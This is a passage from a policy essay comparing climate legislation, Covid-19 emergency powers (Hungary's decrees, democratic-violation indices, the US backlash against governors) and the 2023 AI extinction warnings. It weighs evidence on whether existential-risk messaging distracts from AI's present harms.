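Parliament could also repeal the Act. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to do so, and Reform UK, which was leading the polls at the time, wants to drop net zero altogether. A private member's bill to repeal the Act is before the Commons (UK Parliament, *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill*, 2026), though such bills rarely pass. A government with a majority could repeal the Act, but it would have to win votes in both Houses and defend the decision in public, a higher bar than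 Kent's councillors faced. North Northamptonshire, another Reform council, dropped its 2030 target but then said it would keep working towards the national one because it is the law.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is probably to pass a law while attention is high, with duties that recur after attention has fallen. Whether the law calls the problem an emergency seems to matter very little. Copying the Climate Change Act itself would be harder.

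Carbon budgets work because everyone can count in the same unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and scientists know roughly how much warming a given number of tonnes will cause. AI has no such unit. The usual candidate, the amount of computation used to train a model, is a proxy for the model's abilities, which are themselves a proxy for how dangerous it is. Hulme's complaint about carbon applies with more force to AI, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. For the same reason, a cap on computation that Parliament fixed in 2026 for 2038 would be meaningless long before then.

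AI also develops much faster. The Climate Change Act took more than three years to go from a campaigners' draft to law. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, release new ones every few months, so a committee that reported once a year would often be assessing models already out of date. This strengthens the Wisconsin professor's argument that a slow start leads to rushed and undemocratic decisions later. It also makes deadlines riskier, because forecasts of when AI will become dangerous are far less certain than forecasts of warming, and a campaign that names a year could be publicly wrong within two or three years.

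Interest in climate change fell by more than two-thirds in under five years, even though people can see floods and heatwaves. People who warn about losing control of AI are mostly describing something that hasn't happened, so they may find it even harder to hold attention, unless there is a serious accident. Warnings about AI taking jobs are in a better position, because people notice when they or their children can't find work.

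Scientists also agree less about AI than about climate change. The wave of climate emergency declarations followed an IPCC report, and nearly all climate scientists agreed that humans were warming the planet. AI researchers disagree about whether and when advanced systems could cause a catastrophe. A politician who declares an AI emergency has to choose which experts to believe, and opponents will easily find others who disagree. This would also make it harder to appoint an independent committee, since the choice of members could largely determine its advice.

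The last difference, that only a handful of companies train frontier AI, partly makes up for the others. Emissions come from billions of cars, boilers and farms, so climate policy has to reach into people's homes, and much of the recent opposition in Britain has been about household bills. An AI regulator could in principle inspect every frontier company without the help of hundreds of councils. But those companies also hold most of the knowledge the regulator would need. The Climate Change Committee can work largely from published science and national statistics. An AI committee with the same advisory role would depend on what the companies chose to tell it, so its advice would be of little use without a legal right to examine their models.

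## Covid-19 and emergency rule

National governments that declared an emergency over Covid-19 in the spring of 2020 gained real powers, unlike the councils that declared a climate emergency. They closed schools and businesses, shut borders, ordered people to stay at home and, in some countries, ruled by decree for months or years. At least 125 declared a state of emergency on health grounds, according to *The architecture of emergency constitutions*. For a few months the pandemic took priority over almost everything else in politics, which makes it the best available test of the exception claim.

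A state of emergency usually suspends some rights and moves power from parliament and the courts to the executive. But whether a government declared one is a poor guide to how much power it took. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that monitors democracy, reported in *Pandemic states of emergency* that the strongest democracies and the most authoritarian regimes were both less likely to declare an emergency than weak democracies and hybrid regimes. Authoritarian leaders have few legal limits to suspend, and some strong democracies could manage with ordinary health law, as Germany did.

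### Decrees and the checks on them

*The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2020) surveyed more than a hundred countries and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments often constrained national leaders during the pandemic. At least one of these checks operated in 82% of the countries. Some courts required governments to follow the right procedure, others weighed restrictions against rights, and a few ordered governments to do more against the virus. These findings challenge legal theorists' long-standing assumption that checks and balances largely disappear in a crisis because only the executive has the information and speed to respond.

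Ginsburg and Versteeg think the older theory fails for Covid-19 because it was modelled on wars and terrorist attacks. A pandemic moves more slowly, the relevant information is scattered among hospitals and towns, and the national government needs local ones to carry out its orders. By this reasoning, an AI accident that spread within hours would leave less room for checks than Covid-19 did.

New Zealand's High Court ruled that part of a popular lockdown, which began on 26 March 2020, was unlawful. In Courts of New Zealand's *Borrowdale v D G of Health*, the claimant argued that the Prime Minister and others had publicly told people to accept tighter restrictions than the legal order then in force required. The court agreed that August, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Challenge to legality of lockdown succeeds in New Zealand* (2020) explains. The judges thought the first nine days of lockdown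 had been necessary, reasonable and proportionate, but no law had authorised them, so they breached the country's Bill of Rights Act. Although the ruling came months too late to free anyone from the lockdown, it showed ministers that a good reason for a restriction doesn't make it legal.

Hungary, by contrast, stayed under emergency rule for six years, apart from a break of a few months in 2020. This began on 11 March 2020, when Viktor Orbán's government declared a "state of danger", which let it override acts of parliament by decree. *Government by Decree* (Horváth, 2026) describes how, after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the government spent three months issuing decrees about the war under an emergency it had declared for the pandemic. In May 2022 the governing majority amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could justify a state of danger, and the government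 declared a new one the same day.

Horváth counted 1,081 emergency decrees between March 2020 and the end of 2024. Of these, 455 overrode provisions in a total of 224 acts of parliament, most often the electricity act and far less often health laws. At least a hundred decrees had no discernible connection to the pandemic or the war. One cut the sales tax on hop-on hop-off sightseeing buses from 27% to 5%, and another let officials hold public hearings without the public present, while residents of some towns were fighting plans for battery factories. The government published its reasons for only 10 of the 1,081 decrees.

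Hungary's parliament had to authorise extensions of emergency rule and could repeal any decree, and the Constitutional Court could review decrees. But the governing parties had a two-thirds majority in parliament and had elected every judge on the court. A survey that counts formal oversight can easily miss this. The government issued fewer emergency decrees as each crisis eased, and by the last nine months of 2024 they made up less than a fifth of all government decrees, but it kept the power to issue them. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, the government used a decree in February 2026 to end court cases that Budapest and other municipalities had brought over payments they owed the state.

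Emergency rule ended on 14 May 2026, after Orbán lost an election to Péter Magyar. Magyar called it a return to "normality", Horvath and Blackburn (2026) reported for Euronews. After six years, though, even opponents of rule by decree couldn't simply end it, because about 160 emergency decrees were still in force and would have lapsed overnight. Magyar had asked the outgoing government to extend the state of danger by a few weeks, but it refused. The new parliament spent its first sitting turning emergency decrees, including a fuel price subsidy and a cap on retailers' profit margins, into ordinary law, as described in Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026).

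### Counting violations of democratic standards

Researchers at the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which measures democracy around the world, studied how common abuses were in 144 countries from March to December 2020 (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, *Pandemic backsliding*, 2021). They judged countries against the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that lets states suspend some rights in an emergency if the measures are necessary, proportionate, temporary and non-discriminatory. Research assistants coded 15 indicators, which the team combined into seven types of violation and then into an index from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible).

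The index didn't count lockdowns, school closures or postponed elections as violations in themselves. A lockdown counted only if it was indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced. This is a sensible choice, but it means the index measures how governments abused emergency rule, not how much they restricted daily life.

| Type of violation | Countries, March to December 2020 |
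|---|---|
| Major restrictions on the media | 90 |
| Emergency measures with no time limit | 51 |
| Official disinformation about Covid-19 | 39 |
| Severe limits on the legislature | 29 |
| Discriminatory measures | 24 |
| Breaches of rights that states may never suspend | 11 |
| Widespread abusive enforcement | 6 |

Only 14 countries had no violations. Autocracies did worse on average, but the correlation between the index and a country's level of democracy in 2019 was a moderate −0.55, and several democracies scored badly. The United States, for instance, appears under disinformation because President Trump promoted hydroxychloroquine, an unproven treatment. The media figure probably overstates the pandemic's effect. Coders often couldn't separate new restrictions from old ones, so they took the general state of press freedom into account, and a country with long-standing censorship would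 have scored badly even without new restrictions.

*Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up that ran to June 2021, found that violations had declined. The average score fell from 0.24 to 0.18 in a year, and the number of countries with major violations fell from 37 to 19. Courts contributed to the decline in some poorer countries. Lesotho's High Court ruled that the prime minister had illegally shut down parliament, and Malawi's courts blocked a national lockdown that had bypassed the legislature. In El Salvador, the courts ruled against President Nayib Bukele three times over arbitrary detentions, but he ignored them and in May 2021 orchestrated a purge of the judges involved.

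Governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, and every democracy that postponed an election in the first eight months of 2020 agreed a new date when it did so. Researchers still disagree about whether the pandemic did lasting damage to democracy. The review *COVID-19 and democracy* cites work arguing that the pandemic sped up an existing concentration of power in El Salvador, Georgia, India and Indonesia, and other work that found no such acceleration in the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

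Leaders who broke democratic standards often said they did so to save lives. Edgell and colleagues tested this claim by comparing each country's index score with its reported Covid-19 deaths per million in the same quarter, controlling for deaths in the previous quarter, health spending, the age and health of the population, and the level of democracy. They found no relationship. The estimate slightly favoured violations, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about half the time.

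If authoritarian governments hid deaths, violations would look more effective than they were, which would strengthen the finding that violations were not associated with fewer deaths. Media restrictions were linked to lower reported deaths, which Edgell and colleagues attribute mainly to under-reporting. Abusive enforcement was linked to more deaths, perhaps because police violence made people less willing to comply, or because police became violent where people were already not complying. The overall result also held for excess deaths (deaths above the usual number), though only 63 of the countries had usable figures.

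A more serious weakness is that the result wasn't stable over time. Violations were associated with more deaths in the third quarter of 2020 and fewer in the fourth, and the two roughly cancel out. Nine months of data can't settle the matter, and the researchers call their findings suggestive. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* points the same way, however, since countries with better-functioning democracies had lower excess mortality.

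Even so, some restrictions appear to have worked, and checks on governments sometimes had drawbacks. Edgell and colleagues cite evidence from Africa that stricter limits on movement reduced infections, and other studies in which more democratic countries were slower to impose lockdowns and close schools. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* notes that some courts forced governments to withdraw useful quarantine and testing rules. So there is decent evidence that governments did not need to censor journalists or sideline parliament, but much less on whether they should have waited for parliament before acting.

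### Trust in governments

In the first weeks, support for governments rose in several countries. Political scientists call this the rally-around-the-flag effect, which they had mostly studied after terrorist attacks. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* summarises the early evidence. In Denmark, trust in political institutions rose during the first three weeks of lockdown, even among unemployed people, who were especially exposed to the economic damage. In New Zealand, trust in the government rose within 18 days. Across several European countries, people became more satisfied with democracy and more likely to say they would vote for the governing party.

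One explanation is that frightened people rally behind whoever is in charge. Another, which is the European study's interpretation, is that people thought the lockdown was the right decision. The difference matters because support that depends on approving of a policy should fall when the policy seems to go wrong.

The review *Social Cohesion and COVID-19* reports that people in the UK trusted each other more and felt more united during the first wave, but that nearly all the indicators were back to their pre-pandemic levels by September 2020. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* describes a series of surveys in England. Trust in the government's ability to control the virus was lowest, at 27.7%, around New Year 2021, when cases were at their highest and a third lockdown was about to begin. By late March it had risen to 44.0%.

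This looks more like a judgment of results than a reaction to a loss of freedom, because trust was lowest just before the strictest rules returned. But by late March cases had fallen, restrictions were beginning to ease and around 30 million people in the UK had received a vaccine dose, so the surveys can't show which of these changes people were responding to. Scandal could also have affected trust. In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief adviser, had driven across England during lockdown, and many people concluded that the rules didn't apply to those who wrote them. It isn't well understood how much each of these contributed to the later fall in trust.

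Weiss (2021), in *Binding the Bound*, proposes a cause more directly related to democratic procedure. US state emergency laws gave governors alone almost all the power to make pandemic rules, which Weiss argues may partly explain why so many people resisted them. In the terms used earlier, the rules lacked input and throughput legitimacy. This explanation is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from that of party loyalty, which strongly shaped Americans' views of Covid-19. A vote in parliament doesn't necessarily prevent resistance. In November 2020, thousands of people protested in Berlin while the Bundestag voted to give Germany's restrictions a firmer basis in law.

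### Did Covid-19 push out worry about the climate?

If people have a finite pool of worry, Covid-19 should have reduced their concern about older threats. The best test compares the same people before and after the pandemic began. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, when much of the country was still under fairly strict lockdown.

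Views on climate change had hardly shifted. Answers to three of four questions about its seriousness showed no significant difference, and the score on the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People were very slightly more convinced than before that climate change was real and caused by humans. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the UK, 43% chose Covid-19 and 42% climate change. For the world as a whole, 55% chose climate change and 33% Covid-19. Two smaller surveys, with about 300 people each in the United States and the UK, had also found little sign of a drop in concern, although they questioned different people each time.

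Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million tweets from the UK, with different results. In the year before the pandemic, 0.145% of tweets contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020 the share fell by more than half, to 0.064%, while 1.5% of tweets contained "covid".

People apparently still believed that climate change was serious but talked about it much less. This is roughly what one would expect if attention is scarce but opinions are fairly stable, and the later British polls on climate change show the same split. The survey doesn't quite test the original hypothesis, though, because it asked what people believed, not how worried they felt. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, describes the evidence as mixed and cites some studies in which climate worry fell during the pandemic and others in which it fell during armed conflicts.

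The tweets may matter more than the survey for democratic government, because legislators have limited time and respond to what people are currently pressing for. They feel little pressure to act on concerns that voters still hold but have stopped mentioning.

### The case that priority worked

Vaccines are the strongest evidence that putting one problem first can work. The UK authorised a Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps. Governments sped up development by spending money they might lose. The US programme Operation Warp Speed committed more than $10 billion and paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented between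 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

Income support also reduced poverty while it lasted. In March 2020 the US Senate passed a relief package worth about $2 trillion by 96 votes to 0. Counting government benefits as income, the US poverty rate fell from nearly 12% in 2019 to under 8% in 2021, even though the pandemic severely disrupted work. It rose above 12% in 2022, after most of the payments had ended.

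But the exception claim contributed rather little to these successes. Congress approved the money for both. American regulators cleared the vaccines under an emergency procedure that Congress had written into law years earlier, with its own conditions. In both cases legislators agreed that the problem should take priority, then acted unusually fast within the ordinary system.

Lockdowns are the better argument for exceptional powers. In March 2020, infections in many places were doubling roughly every three or four days. At a doubling time of three and a half days, infections grow sixteenfold during a two-week debate, and more careful drafting cannot make up for that. New Zealand's court accepted the substance of this point, though it ruled the first nine days of the lockdown unlawful.

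However, the argument weakens quickly. The UK parliament passed a long Coronavirus Act in under a week that same month, so even a rushed legislature can usually act within a few weeks. By the summer of 2020 the main questions were how long to keep schools closed, which businesses to reopen and who should bear the cost. These were political choices that epidemiologists had no special authority to make. Ginsburg and Versteeg similarly argue that checks matter most where the best response is unclear and societies can reasonably differ over how to weigh safety against liberty.

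### The backlash against emergency powers

The loss of legitimacy is clearest in the United States, where all fifty governors used sweeping emergency powers. The highest courts of Michigan and Wisconsin struck down some of the governors' orders, as *Emergency Powers and State Legislative Capacity During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes. Legislators in fifteen states then passed laws restricting what governors can do in an emergency. Including Michigan, where a court cut the governor's powers at the legislature's request, the changes cover about 43% of the US population, according to Schwab (2026) in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*.

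Some of the new laws end emergency declarations after a set time, in one case only ten days, unless the legislature extends them. Others forbid particular measures, such as closing businesses or limiting religious gatherings. Health officials also lost powers. In 2021, Ohio's legislature overrode the governor's veto to pass a law that lets legislators rescind the state health department's orders.

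Schwab considers these limits a shortsighted overcorrection, since they don't apply only to pandemics. In Kentucky, a governor's disaster orders now lapse after thirty days unless the legislature, which meets part-time, approves an extension. If tornadoes hit the state and a dam failed, a lapse could stall both the rescue effort and the federal aid that depends on an active declaration. Schwab also argues that some of the legislatures that took these powers were gerrymandered, so a party with a minority of the votes could overrule a governor elected by the whole state.

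That last complaint is less persuasive for Pennsylvania, which went furthest and where Schwab had served as the government's general counsel. After legislators there failed to override the governor's vetoes, they put constitutional amendments on the ballot, and voters approved them in May 2021. Whatever their merits, the amendments have about as much input legitimacy as a rule can have.

A better design would probably have required legislators to take part from the beginning. Schwab suggests that an emergency declaration should automatically call the legislature into session, that governors should report more on their actions, and that legislators should be able to change a single order without ending the whole emergency. Under such rules in 2020, governors might have had to share the decisions and the blame with legislators, who would have had less reason to retaliate afterwards.

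Downs expected the institutions created during a burst of alarm to outlive it. In these sixteen states, emergency powers ended up weaker than before the alarm, because a large part of the public and its representatives had come to see them as a threat, not because people had grown bored.

### Panic and neglect

Governments usually cut money for preparedness in large part because they lose interest. Public health experts call this a cycle of panic and neglect, in which an outbreak frightens governments into spending, then they cut the budget once it fades, until the next outbreak. The main US programme for preparing hospitals received about $500 million a year in the early 2000s, after the September 11 and anthrax attacks, but only about $275 million by the time Covid-19 arrived.

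Covid-19 renewed the push to fund pandemic preparedness. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank estimated that the world needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding for it. The Pandemic Fund, created that year to help fill the gap, started with about $2 billion. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the most successful Covid-19 shots. Distrust of the vaccines played a larger part in that decision than neglect of preparedness.

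The most ambitious attempt to make the lessons last is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted on 20 May 2025 after more than three years of negotiations. Governments reached agreement partly by leaving the hardest question to an annex, which is supposed to set out how countries share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and what vaccines, tests and treatments they get in return. Poorer countries had good reason to insist on getting something in return, because they had waited far longer than rich ones for Covid-19 vaccines.

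The annex was due at the May 2026 assembly but wasn't ready, and all member states supported more talks (Health Policy Watch, *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*). That September, one of the architects of the original accord publicly warned about delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November, governments again promised to finish, this time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

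Until they do, no country can sign or ratify the agreement. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to *Member States approve WHO Pandemic Agreement in World Health Assembly Committee*, a notice from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Many of these will have to pass through national parliaments, some of which now contain parties that won votes by opposing lockdowns. Even if the talks succeed on the new schedule, the agreement will not bind any country until more than seven years after the emergency that prompted it.

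## The 2023 warnings of human extinction from AI

Climate change and Covid-19 were already doing damage when governments declared emergencies over them. In two short public statements in the spring of 2023, scientists and campaigners asked governments to give similar priority to a possible future harm, human extinction caused by AI. Researchers had written about this possibility for decades, but politicians had rarely mentioned it.

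### A letter and a sentence

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the letter on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market. The letter asked governments to impose a pause if the companies did not quickly agree to a public and verifiable one. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, government tracking of very large computing facilities, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

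Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories a week later, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by 5 May there were 27,565. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed, as did the economist Daron Acemoglu. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on sale, but no company paused.

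On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a far shorter text. The *Statement on AI Risk* says in a single sentence that the world should make preventing AI from wiping out humanity "a global priority alongside" other dangers to whole societies, and it names nuclear war and pandemics as examples. The signatories included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most advanced models. The sentence contains no proposal, which is probably why rivals could all sign it.

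The organisers mainly wanted to make it more acceptable to discuss extinction from AI in public. In their launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without looking extreme. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

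By that measure the statement worked quickly. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament that September, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note. In November the British government held an international summit on AI safety, and several countries set up public bodies to test AI models.

According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 American voters also endorsed the one-sentence warning when a pollster read it to them in July 2023, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates the following year. But the warning doesn't name anything that should get less attention to make room for AI, so people could endorse it without giving up another priority.

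The May sentence makes at most a weak ranking claim, since someone could sign it and still think nuclear war more urgent. The March letter, by contrast, makes a trumping claim, because it puts safety ahead of commercial competition and any good the next models might have done during the six-month pause. Its signatories did not explain how a government would impose a moratorium. Legislatures rarely pass laws within weeks except in emergencies such as a pandemic, so a government that took the request literally might have needed emergency powers. Yet the signatories also argued for more democracy, writing that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

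### The argument from stakes

The case for priority has four premises, though neither document sets it out in full: AI could cause a vast loss, the chance of this is too high to ignore, there is little time to prevent it, and governments won't act unless somebody presses them. Critics have disputed all four.

The size of the loss is the least disputed part of the warnings, since about eight billion people are alive today. In a survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent estimated a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. If that outcome meant the death of everyone, the expected loss would be 400 million lives. Even at a probability of one in a thousand, it would be eight million, slightly more than the official death toll of Covid-19.

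Some philosophers reach much larger numbers by counting people not yet born. A low estimate in this literature is that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸), at least five times as many as Covid-19 vaccines saved in their first year. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did the most to found the study of existential risk, used figures as high as 10⁵⁴.

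In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that such calculations can justify almost anything. They draw a comparison with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but the offer is so large that someone who strictly maximises expected value would hand over the wallet. With numbers like Bostrom's, a tiny chance of an AI catastrophe would likewise outweigh every hospital and school. Cremer and Kemp add that few people share the moral theory behind the calculations. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results.

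The argument can be made without counting the unborn. Cremer and Kemp themselves think most people would agree that humanity should avoid extinction. But if only living people count, AI belongs in the same class as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which could also kill billions. That supports the word "alongside" in the May statement, but it doesn't support putting AI above everything else unless AI is also much more likely than the others to cause a catastrophe.

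It is much harder to settle whether the chance is high enough to worry about. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that nobody can estimate it. Insurers can price fire cover because many houses have burned down, but no such record exists for the risk from AI. According to Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the paper (2025), they conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities.

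Bareis and colleagues make a related complaint about the academic literature. They searched two large databases in September 2024, narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness, though nobody knows how to test for consciousness and a system could do harm without it. The complaint looks fair for those 81 papers. But the search excluded preprints and company reports, where researchers publish much of the technical work on AI risk, so the review isn't a good test of the strongest case for existential risk.

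*Nature* had made the same criticism more bluntly in an editorial in June 2023. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to it, takes its title from the principle that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. Superpowers have never fought a nuclear war, so nobody can calculate how often such wars happen, yet governments spend heavily on preventing one. Critics also lack the data to dismiss the danger from AI, because they would have to be confident that the chance is very low, perhaps below one in ten thousand. This argument seems right, but it is a better reason to investigate the risk and prepare for it than to accept drastic measures, because the dangers of those measures are uncertain too.

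Progress in AI has since made part of the sceptical case harder to defend. By late 2026, AI systems were far better at mathematics and programming than the models available when Bareis and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor were writing, and they did a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work no longer sounds like science fiction. But the extinction argument also requires that people lose control of such AI, and capability alone is weak evidence that they would.

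### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the 2023 signatories mainly about time. They see AI as a normal technology and argue that people should not treat it as a separate species that may soon become superintelligent. They offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for policy. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

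The prediction relies on older research into how technologies spread. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, separate the invention of new methods, the development of useful products and their adoption. People and organisations then still have to adapt. A better model is progress in invention, but a hospital that wants to use it has to buy or build a product, check that it is safe, retrain its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects of AI to take decades. If they are right, legislatures have time to respond in the ordinary way and no reason to give AI absolute priority.

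They therefore propose, in the version that the Knight First Amendment Institute published, "resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks", meaning that societies should become better at absorbing and recovering from many kinds of harm. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself, for example by funding research on risks and monitoring what AI is doing. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligence will be hard to control, which they argue would make things much worse. For instance, keeping the technology in a few hands might reduce the risk of misuse by terrorists, but it would give those few enormous power.

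The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The group disputes six of the essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. It also rejects the idea that governments can label some risks "speculative" and put them aside. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens says she thinks the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be correct but doesn't make the essay false.

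The events of 2026 haven't settled this, because the two sides were partly predicting different things. Fast progress in what models can do is evidence against a speed limit on invention, but much weaker evidence against slow adoption, since a hospital's lawyers still have to approve the use of a model that can prove hard theorems. AI research itself is the exception. The companies that build AI can use a new model the day it is ready, without persuading an outside customer, so the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weakest where the AI Futures Project expects progress to speed up. That makes it risky to count on having decades. A government could still hold the normal-technology view about most of the economy and a much more urgent one about a few laboratories, which seems the most sensible reading of the evidence so far. It would then give high priority to a narrow set of rules.

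Governments' quick response in 2023 gives some support to the last premise, that politics won't act unprompted. By early November, about seven months after the pause letter, President Biden had signed a long executive order on AI, and 28 countries and the European Union had endorsed a declaration at the British summit. Many other things were prompting them, above all the popularity of ChatGPT, so the response can't be credited to the statements alone. Presidents and ministers also did most of this. Congress held hearings that year but did not pass a law on frontier AI, so the pressure of 2023 was not enough to produce a durable federal law.

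### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

The 2023 statements angered many researchers who study the harms AI already causes. They argued that talk of extinction diverts attention from problems such as biased decisions, false information and exploited workers. This is Downs's and Hulme's worry about scarce attention, applied to problems within AI. *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's "AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Some critics added that such talk helps AI companies because it makes their products sound powerful and points regulators towards hypothetical future systems.

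The most direct test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Each person took part in only one experiment. Some read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in subject but not in tone.

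Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about extinction differed from those of the control group. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

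| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
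| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. Concern about immediate harms was also higher in six of seven comparisons, though only one of those differences is statistically clear. In every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

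The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study in how much immediate harms would matter, the question closest to the critics' worry. That fall narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The larger third study, partly meant to check such results, found a small rise instead. A simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real. So a strong distraction effect on individual opinion looks unlikely, but a weak one remains possible.

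The experiments have bigger limits. Participants read five headlines once, while the critics were complaining about months of coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas budgets and parliamentary timetables force a choice between risks. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

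The evidence on institutions is thinner, but it doesn't favour the critics either. Biden's order covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. In the same week, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned AI's present effects. The critics' best example is the British summit, where three of the four discussions of risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and the fourth was about effects on society. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers that an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as climate summits rarely cover local air pollution. It finds the distraction argument largely unsupported.

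*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news from 27 countries and found that existential risk was also a small part of the coverage of AI's dangers, well behind social and legal risks. Environmental harm came last, which suggests that an issue can be neglected for reasons unrelated to extinction.

### What moves the public

If warnings of extinction do not displace other worries, this may be partly because few people respond to them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least persuasive.

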